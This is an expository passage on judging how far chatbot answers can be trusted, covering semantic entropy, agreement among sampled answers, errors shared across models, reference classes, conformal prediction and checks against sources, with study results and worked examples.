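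Ten different answers would give the highest possible score, about 2.30. Ten identical answers would give zero whether or not the composer was born in Leeds, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer.

The entropy score applies to the question as a whole. In the first row, "Leeds" and "York" both have a score of 0.33, although a reader who happened to get "York" should be much more doubtful. A simpler measure, often called self-consistency or agreement, is the share of answers that fall in the same group, which is 0.9 for "Leeds" and 0.1 for "York".

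Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of the probabilities. If the model has a 90% chance of answering "Leeds", all ten answers will be "Leeds" about 35% of the time, and the entropy will be zero even though the model sometimes answers differently. Three answers are much weaker evidence, because all three will be "Leeds" about a third of the time even if the chance of that answer is only 70%.

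Grouping by meaning can go wrong too. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. Their program put the two versions in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. The result can also depend on the order of the answers, as Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. If the program treats "autumn 1998" as equivalent to both "September 1998" and "October 1998", all three will share a group when "autumn" comes first, but "October" will start a new group when "September" comes first.

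### Tests on older and newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now outdated. Four question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and school mathematics, and a fifth came from Google searches. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, so grouping answers by meaning made a large difference.

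The researchers also adapted the method to longer text, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. A program split each biography into separate claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the program measured how well the new answers matched each other and the original claim. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

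Later results vary more by subject. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia for Llama 3.2 3B, but 0.74 on life sciences and 0.69 on medical questions. The figures for Qwen3 4B were 0.84, 0.72 and 0.65. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-4.1, reports results for one model on eight question sets, ranging from 0.745 on trivia to 0.454 on school arithmetic, which is slightly worse than chance. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did better on all eight, scoring from 0.533 to 0.759, so a user who can't see word probabilities may be no worse off.

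Measuring how many words the sampled answers share can work as well as semantic entropy. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested both methods on two compressed models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Word overlap had an AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.873 for Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 0.691 and 0.892 for semantic entropy. The differences were within the margin of error, which was wide because Llama got only 12 of the 200 trivia questions right and Qwen only 5. Word overlap suits trivia, where most answers are a name or a date, but would probably work less well on answers written in full sentences.

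These newer tests mostly used small models, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the tests don't show how well the method works on the leading models of 2026.

### Agreement compared with stated confidence and probes

As described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers had about twice the resolution of the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated in words. They also tested a probe of the models' hidden activity. Over all the test questions, the expected calibration errors (ECE) of stated confidence, the probe and agreement were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But the signals were not all available for the same questions. The table adds the probe to the earlier figures for the 842 questions that had all three:

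| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The square root of the resolution is the typical distance between a confidence group's success rate and the overall rate of 28%. That distance is about 18 percentage points for stated confidence, 23 for the probe and 25 for agreement. Sorting the answers by agreement therefore produced groups whose success rates were typically furthest from 28%, some far above it and some far below.

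Sorting the answers perfectly into right and wrong groups would give a resolution of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Agreement's resolution was about a third of that, and stated confidence's was about a sixth. Agreement was the most informative of the three signals, but most of the uncertainty about which answers were right remained.

Reasoning models gave a different ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. Each model stated its confidence as a percentage with every answer. When there were several answers, the researchers took the most common one and averaged its stated confidences. They also tried a combined score, the mean of that average and the share of answers that agree. If two answers match and have stated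 confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is (1 + 0.85) / 2, or about 0.93. If they differ, agreement is only 0.5, and an answer stated at 90% scores 0.7.

| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 8 answers | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers | Combined, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
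| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Agreement among eight answers did better than a single stated percentage but slightly worse than the average of eight percentages. Law was among the exceptions, with agreement reaching 0.668 and the averaged percentages only 0.594. Del and colleagues suggest that a model may already work through several possible answers in one long chain of reasoning and discard some, so sampling more chains adds less information. The combined score did best in all three areas, and with only two answers it beat either signal alone with eight, evidently because the two signals catch different errors.

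### When a model repeats the same error

In the earlier example, a model gave the myth about the Great Wall of China a probability of 90%. If asked ten times, the model would typically repeat the myth nine times. This is the 9/1 split in the table, and its low entropy of 0.33 would make the myth look like a fact the model had learned well. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't designed for errors of this kind.

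*From Sampling to Cognition*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Li, He and colleagues, shows the pattern in Llama-3-8B, an open model. The researchers drew ten answers to each of a set of trivia questions and plotted the share of right answers against the entropy (spread) of the wrong ones. When all ten answers to a question were wrong, they were sometimes scattered over many possibilities, which the researchers call "dispersed wrong", and sometimes nearly all the same, which they call "stably wrong". They don't report how many questions fell into each group.

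Li and colleagues then trained models to state confidence that reflects this difference. When all ten sampled answers are wrong, the target is:

target = 0.25 × (1 − share of refusals) × (1 − entropy of the wrong answers / ln 10)

The model's stated confidence is meant to match how consistently it gives an answer, so ten different wrong answers give a confidence target of 0, and ten identical wrong answers give 25%. This teaches the model to express more confidence in an error it repeats than in a guess that changes each time, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the answer is true.

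The training improved stated confidence overall. Averaged over six question sets, ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. In a further test, Llama-3-8B's average confidence fell from 9.9 to 9.1 out of 10 on questions it always got right, and from 9.3 to 5.4 on questions it always got wrong. But the second group included only questions where its wrong answers varied widely, so the test doesn't show whether the training helped when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

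Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often language models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question, they took a model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same as the first. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but their self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so, and so made up more of their total errors.

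In the four models tested, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low results follow almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and looks less trustworthy whenever it varies a little between samples. Trained probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they stayed well above chance.

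Agreement among repeated answers is less reassuring when a model often gives the same wrong answer each time. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and ten sampled answers all agree on 720 of those. If they also all agree on 60 of the 200 questions it gets wrong, 92% of the unanimous answers are right, compared with 36% of the rest. If they all agree on 120 of the 200, only 86% of the unanimous answers are right, which is not much better than the model's overall accuracy of 80%.

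When researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly, some of its errors varied and others stayed the same. *Unstable Intelligence*, a study in *Rutgers Business Review* led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, tested it on more than 700 research hypotheses, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers asked ten times, in identical wording, whether research had found each hypothesis true or false. *Unstable Intelligence* reports that the 2025 version, GPT-5 mini, was right 80% of the time. It was right in all ten attempts for only 73% of the hypotheses, and several got five "true" answers and five "false" ones, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

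These figures imply that on the other 27% of statements, ChatGPT was right in only about a quarter of its attempts. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so ChatGPT must have answered many of these statements wrongly in most or all attempts. One likely reason is a bias towards answering "true", since its accuracy was only 16.4% on hypotheses that research had not supported. Repeating the question would reveal the statements on which its answers split five and five, but not the false statements it called true all ten times.

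### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can expose errors that depend on one phrasing, because it changes the text from which the model computes its probabilities. A model that names the club where Oasis first played may fail when given the club and asked for the band, as the tests of stored and recalled facts showed. An answer that stays the same across several wordings probably doesn't depend on the phrasing, but it can still be false, since a myth that thousands of pages repeat in many forms will also stay the same.

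A changed answer is also harder to interpret when the question has been reworded than when it is repeated exactly, because the new wording may ask something slightly different. "The largest city" could mean the largest by population or by area. A leading question such as "Wasn't she born in York?" could change the answer by itself. For a fair test, the rewording has to keep the same meaning and avoid suggesting an answer.

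There is little direct evidence on whether rewording a question catches more errors than simply repeating it. *BEACON* (2026) used an error detector with 31 signals, one of which was how stable the answer stayed when the question was reworded. The detector's best AUROC on the researchers' own test was 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, but that gain comes from all the signals together.

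In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated percentages, token probabilities and probes, on 11 models. Most of the estimates stayed about the same, as they should, when the researchers reworded the instructions and the answer kept its meaning. But most also changed too little when the answer itself changed. The researchers did not test agreement between answers as a confidence estimate, because their own measures already compare several answers.

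Their simulation shows why this flaw is easy to miss. Each simulated question has its own chance of a right answer, from 0% to 100%. An estimator that reports this chance regardless of the answer given has almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. Yet it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Semantic entropy has this limitation too, since it gives one score per question.

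Stated confidence can also depend heavily on how the user asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The results were barely correlated across the three versions (−0.07 to 0.25). The models rated their confidence at 90 or more for 13,121 of 15,000 answers, but passed on 27% of those questions. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never have passed.

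### Asking another model

A second model has different internal numbers and usually somewhat different training, so it may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. They used this to build a better detector by adding a probe of a second model's activity as it reads the first model's answer. The detector's AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.79 and 0.93.

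A less encouraging study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and those of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

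Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Someone who checks one leading chatbot against another is therefore comparing two models that are especially likely to share errors. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this overlap, because accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

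The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's stable errors, including those on questions the second model got right, and the answers were free text, with countless ways to be wrong. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. A reader needs the chance that the second model repeats the first one's error:

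P(same error | first model wrong) = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40. With three wrong options per question, they give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose the second model is also wrong on 100 of the 200 questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 of those 100. They are both right on 700 questions, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 8% of the time. That is still lower than the 20% error rate of either model alone, but about four times as high as when their errors are unrelated.

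Adding more models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

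Comparing two models' answers catches errors much better with some pairs of models than with others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared answers from pairs of models on advanced science questions. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, the share of cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% for one pair to 46.5% for another. A user who picks two chatbots by brand name can't easily tell how often they will make the same mistake.

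Asking a second model to grade the first one's answer has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Checking the answer against a source that doesn't depend on either model avoids this problem.

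### What the extra answers cost

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the program still has to compare them. In Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, it compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, checking in both directions whether one answer implies the other. Ten answers with the same meaning need 18 of these checks, and ten with different meanings need 90. Long texts take even more computation. The biographies in their study contained about seven claims each, so with two questions per claim and three new answers per question, one biography would need about 42 extra answers.

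Repeating a question once takes much less computation than repeating it many times, and it still catches many guesses. A second answer will differ from the first 70% of the time with the 4/3/2/1 split, but only 18% of the time with the 9/1 split. The consistency check in the earlier SimpleQA experiment removed many wrong answers by comparing each answer with a second one.

Repeating a question takes more computation with reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before each answer. In tests by Del and colleagues, going from two answers to eight quadrupled the computation needed for the combined score, but raised its AUROC by 0.04 in mathematics and by only about 0.02 in the other subjects.

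## What an observer can establish before, during and after an answer

Suppose a local historian asks a chatbot where a minor nineteenth-century composer was born, and it answers "Leeds". Before asking, she can know only how well the chatbot has done on similar questions. Once she has the answer, she can examine it and check it against a source, and a parish register may eventually show whether it is right.

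### Which past questions count as similar

In the first worked example, a model correctly answered 62% of 500 questions about the lives of minor historical figures. The historian could take 62% as the chance that the chatbot will name the right town, but her question also fits into smaller groups of similar questions within the 500. The figures for these smaller groups are invented.

| Past questions | Number | Share right |
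|---|---|---|
| Lives of minor figures | 500 | 62% |
| Birthplaces of minor figures | 120 | 55% |
| Lives of minor composers | 40 | 75% |
| Birthplaces of minor composers | 5 | 80% |

All four figures can be accurate but give different estimates for the same question. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A group of five questions is too small for that, since a model with a true success rate from 28% to 99% could plausibly get four of them right. That leaves the questions about composers, at 75%, and the questions about birthplaces, at 55%. Neither group contains the other, so we can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose between them.

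Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest class that no relevant feature divides further. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which features change the success rate. Training coverage and task demands are good candidates, as the predictions from demand levels suggested.

A common compromise is to blend a small group's record with that of the larger group it belongs to. If the historian gives the overall 62% the weight of 20 past questions, the estimate for composers' birthplaces is (4 + 20 × 0.62) / (5 + 20), or about 66%. The weight of 20 is a judgment, and it should be smaller if success rates differ widely between groups, because the overall rate is then a poor guide to any one of them. She should also choose the group before seeing the answer, or she may pick the one that supports what she hopes is true.

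Accuracy can vary a lot within a broad class of questions. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute compared chatbot answers to more than 22,000 prompts with official British government sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied considerably, especially on specialised or less common queries. Someone asking about an unusual case of Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, would learn little from the average accuracy across all public services.

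The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of knowledge. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that the process behind any belief belongs to many types. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process behind his belief is an instance of seeing, of recognising trees and of forming a belief in the afternoon, and these types differ in how often they produce true beliefs. Conee and Feldman called this the generality problem and argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose which type determines whether the belief is justified.

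Some philosophers reply that the context of a conversation determines the type, and others that rival theories of justification face the problem too. Reliabilists need an answer to be able to use their theory to judge whether Smith's belief is justified. The historian only needs an estimate good enough to decide whether to visit an archive, and she can say which class she used.

### How much a clean record proves

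Suppose the historian tries 30 questions whose answers she knows, and the chatbot gets them all right. If its true error rate is e, and the questions are a random sample from one class, then:

P(no errors in n answers) = (1 − e)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence, she sets this to 0.05 and solves for e:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 answers this gives a limit of 9.5%. A chatbot that errs about one time in ten would produce a clean run of 30 about one time in 20. A single mistake among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%. For 300 correct answers in a row, the limit is 1.0%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of answers, gives nearly the same results for clean runs. By that rule, someone who needs an error rate below 0.1%, perhaps for drug doses, would have to see about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

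An estimate of how well a chatbot will answer new questions should count each test question only once, however often it is repeated. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, producing about 1,540 answers per chatbot. Even if one chatbot had answered correctly every time, the estimate should count only 22 successes, which are consistent with an error rate of nearly 13%. Daily repetition measures how stable the answers are over time, which was one of Full Fact's aims.

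### When the record stops applying

A record describes one version of a model, and a company can replace that version without the user noticing. In NewsGuard's audits of chatbots on controversial news topics, summarised in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of prompts that chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the share that led to a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

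NewsGuard treats the chatbots' greater readiness to answer as a key cause. In 2024, 18 of every 69 answers (26%) contained false claims. If the chatbots had kept that error rate while answering every prompt, false claims would have risen only roughly half as much as they did. The rest of the increase could be because chatbots became less accurate on these topics, or because the prompts they used to decline were harder.

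Updates can also make a record too pessimistic. Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that the BBC found serious errors in 51% of AI answers about its news in February 2025 and 37% in a second study later that year.

A new kind of question can mislead even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer questions correctly before they tried. The questions included trivia in English, the same trivia in Marathi (an Indian language), and 201 questions about local events that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports.

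| ECE of confidence before answering | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |

Translation made little difference for GPT-5.4 and somewhat more for Claude, but both models did far worse on local questions. Someone who had tested either model only on translated trivia would have trusted its percentages too much on local news. Kale warns that the question sets also differ in other ways. For example, people graded the local answers and gave partial credit, whereas a matching procedure graded the trivia.

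### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a past record into a guarantee about the next case. It returns a set of possible answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard version. The analyst needs a set of questions with known answers, held back for this purpose, and a score for how poorly a candidate answer fits. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the candidate. With 99 past questions and a target of 90%, the steps are:

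1. Compute the score of the right answer to each of the 99 questions.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. (The position is 0.9 × (99 + 1), rounded up if necessary.)
3. For a new question, keep every candidate with a score at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the model gives Leeds 40% of the probability, York 30%, Hull 20% and Derby 10%. The scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the set is Leeds, York and Hull. If α is the error rate the analyst accepts and n is the number of past questions, the guarantee is:

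1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Here the chance is between 90% and 91%. If the new question is like the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it falls in the lowest 90 places 90% of the time. The upper limit also requires that no scores tie. The method is attractive for language models because it works even if their probabilities aren't calibrated.

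Poor probabilities lead to large sets instead. A model that is wrong on 38% of biographical questions may give the right town almost no probability on more than a tenth of them. The threshold would then be close to 1, and the set might include most of the towns in England. The guarantee would still hold, but the historian would learn very little about the composer.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If half of them are about geography and half about minor figures, the sets could contain the right answer for 98% of the geography questions and only 82% of the biography questions, and still meet the 90% guarantee. She therefore still has to choose a reference class. She could calibrate on biography alone, but would then have fewer past questions to use.

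For longer texts, conformal factuality splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score and deletes those above a threshold. The remaining text is more likely to be true, but it may leave out the fact the reader wanted, such as a person's birthplace.

The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information, as if someone had shuffled the old and new ones together. A new kind of question breaks this assumption, and so does a model update, because the old scores come from a different model. Smaller changes can matter too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four sets of questions while changing the temperature and the precision of the model's stored numbers, which companies often reduce to save money. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially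 overstated how reliable the method was once the settings changed.

### Confidence before and after solving

The historian can ask the chatbot how sure it is either before or after it answers. Kale compared the two approaches. Each model first received only the question, with instructions not to solve it, and estimated its chance of success. It then answered in a separate prompt, reasoning step by step. Finally, it received the question with its own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The English questions included 750 on trivia, 500 on mathematics and 400 logic puzzles.

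| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

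Most of the figures improved after solving, but only three of the 12 changes were clearly larger than the margins of error. GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated on logic. In mathematics, Claude's confidence ranked its answers no better than chance before solving and fairly well afterward. On logic, however, Claude's calibration worsened. Kale suggests that writing out long reasoning can create false certainty.

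The experiment limited each response to 450 tokens, a few hundred words at most. This may have cut some solutions short and made the models less accurate than usual on mathematics and logic. The prompt also labelled the answer as the model's own. In the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, that label raised the models' confidence.

The trivia results are the most relevant to a question about a birthplace, and they showed a slight improvement. Answering a trivia question involves few steps that could reveal a mistake. The historian would probably learn more by asking again in a new chat and seeing whether the town changes.

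Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. The models' average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 84% before solving and still 76% after, and lowest for answers with flawed reasoning. The definition may account for some of this, since an answer counted as invented only if the model had stated the falsehood confidently, while hedged errors went into another group.

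### What a check adds

The historian now looks the composer up in a reference book. Suppose, to choose some round figures, that this check passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers sometimes fail because the book has a misprint or gives the name of a village outside Leeds. Wrong ones sometimes pass because the book repeats the same mistake. Starting from the 62% for minor figures:

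P(right | passed) = (0.62 × 0.95) / (0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.10) = 0.589 / 0.627 ≈ 94%

In 1,000 such cases, 620 answers are right, and 589 of those pass. The other 380 are wrong, and 38 of those pass. Of the 627 answers that pass, 94% are right. Of the 373 that fail, 31 are right, or about 8%.

This result depends most on the share of wrong answers that pass the check. If the historian checks a website that draws on the same sources as the chatbot, perhaps 60% of the wrong answers would pass, and passing would raise the estimate only from 62% to 72%. A second check as good as the reference book would raise the estimate from 94% to 99%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's, so three websites that copied the same obituary count as one check.

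An answer that fails a check is less likely to be wrong in a subject where the model is already reliable. In geography, where 98% of the answers are right, 49 right answers and 18 wrong ones out of every 1,000 would fail. An answer that failed would still have a 73% chance of being right, so it would make sense to examine the check before rejecting the answer.

A program can do the checking, but how well it does so depends heavily on the evidence it has. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports an experiment in which models judged claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking service, had already investigated. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best system scored 0.90 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each type of verdict. Without the summaries it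 scored 0.27. The summaries came from the fact-checks themselves, so the models mainly had to find and apply a conclusion that people had already reached. This helps with old claims that resurface, but not with claims about a composer whom nobody has investigated.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Many chatbots now provide links, which make their answers look as if someone has already checked them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this on news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

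EBU (2025) reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and 45% had at least one significant issue. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems, at 72% of its answers. Tech Brew (2025) gives 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot, so the average without Gemini was about 18%. All four products have changed since then, and news questions are probably harder to source than questions about settled history.

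A statement can be true even if its citation is bad. A chatbot may be right about Leeds but link to a page that never mentions the composer. The link then adds nothing, and the historian is back at her 62%. A citation is a check only if the page exists, contains the claim, is still current and is correct, and any of these conditions can fail.

Sims reports that chatbots in the study often supplied links that did not match the sources they named. Nieman Lab reports that in the BBC's earlier study, 13% of the quotations that chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* relays a case in which an assistant, asked about bird flu, said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a real BBC article from nearly 20 years earlier. A reader who checked only that the article mentioned a trial would have accepted this outdated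 answer.

An impressive list of links may be a bad sign. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions in 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so faults in that model could have affected the result. Harder questions might also lead to more citations and more errors. The finding is still a good reason to open the links rather than trust an answer because it has many of them.

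### Once the outcome is known

If the historian finds the parish register and it confirms that the composer was born in Leeds, she has her answer but learns little about whether 94% was a good estimate. If the register had listed York instead, the estimate might still have been sound, since about six in every 100 answers with that estimate should be wrong.

A single result can even make exaggerated confidence look better. If the answer is right, someone who was 100% sure gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the historian, who was 94% sure, gets (1 − 0.94)² = 0.0036. If the answer is wrong, their scores are 1 and 0.88. When answers of this kind are right 94% of the time, the historian's average score is 0.0564 and the other person's is 0.06. She does better in the long run, but she will have the worse score on 94 questions out of 100. It would take around 250 questions for her advantage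 to reach twice its standard error, the level at which researchers usually stop attributing a difference to chance.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the way someone reached a decision. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision higher when the patient did well, even though the doctor could not have known the result beforehand. To tell a good forecast from a lucky one, an observer has to look at the evidence available at the time and how the forecaster used it.

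In its daily test, for example, Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August Gemini answered 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who had arrived on 1 August. If no boats had arrived that day, the same faulty method would have given the right answer, and comparing it with the official figure would not have revealed the fault.

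The historian should record whether answers turned out to be right, but the way she finds errors can bias the record. It will overstate the error rate if she checks only answers that seem doubtful, and understate it if she learns of mistakes only when a reader complains. She can avoid both biases by checking a random sample of answers.

### Claims that nobody has settled yet

Sometimes no register exists, or nobody has checked it yet. Suppose a picture of a bombed hospital spreads online on Monday, and on Thursday fact-checkers show that an AI program generated it. On Monday, the best answer to "Is this real?" is that nobody has verified the picture. A chatbot that says "fake" that day without any evidence is right only by luck. One that says "yes" is wrong, but its main fault is unjustified certainty. By Friday, the best answer is that the picture is fake, and a chatbot that says "yes" has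 also missed the correction.

Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars, both before and after publishing its own fact-checks. Several models gave false information at both times. A lack of published corrections can explain only the earlier errors. After publication, a chatbot could still fail to find the fact-check or to use it. The test can't provide a general error rate, because Full Fact picks claims that are already misleading people.

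NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published two days later, reported a more favourable result. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. On average, chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

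The two tests are compatible. NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-check documents, so somebody had already investigated every claim, whereas Full Fact also asked before its fact-check had appeared. With 30 questions, a score of 75% for a single chatbot is consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 87%.

Some once-settled claims become unsettled or false, such as who holds an office after a model's training cutoff. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact found DeepSeek still naming Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots said England last won a major football trophy in 2025 on some days and in 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in 2025. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were correct, out of date or about something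 that had not happened yet.

For an open question, an observer can still check what evidence exists and when it appeared, and can treat any answer as a forecast to score later. Only claims that someone eventually resolves can be scored. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that spread widely, so a chatbot's accuracy on resolved claims may differ from its accuracy on the rest.

### Formal limits on automatic detection

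A program that could detect false answers on its own would save the historian a lot of work. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether this is possible in principle. In their setup, a detector starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it, but no information about which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model is able to produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model can produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

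They prove that this is possible only when a learner could eventually identify the real world from true statements alone. In their work on language learning, E. Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) had already shown that a learner can't do this for most collections of worlds.

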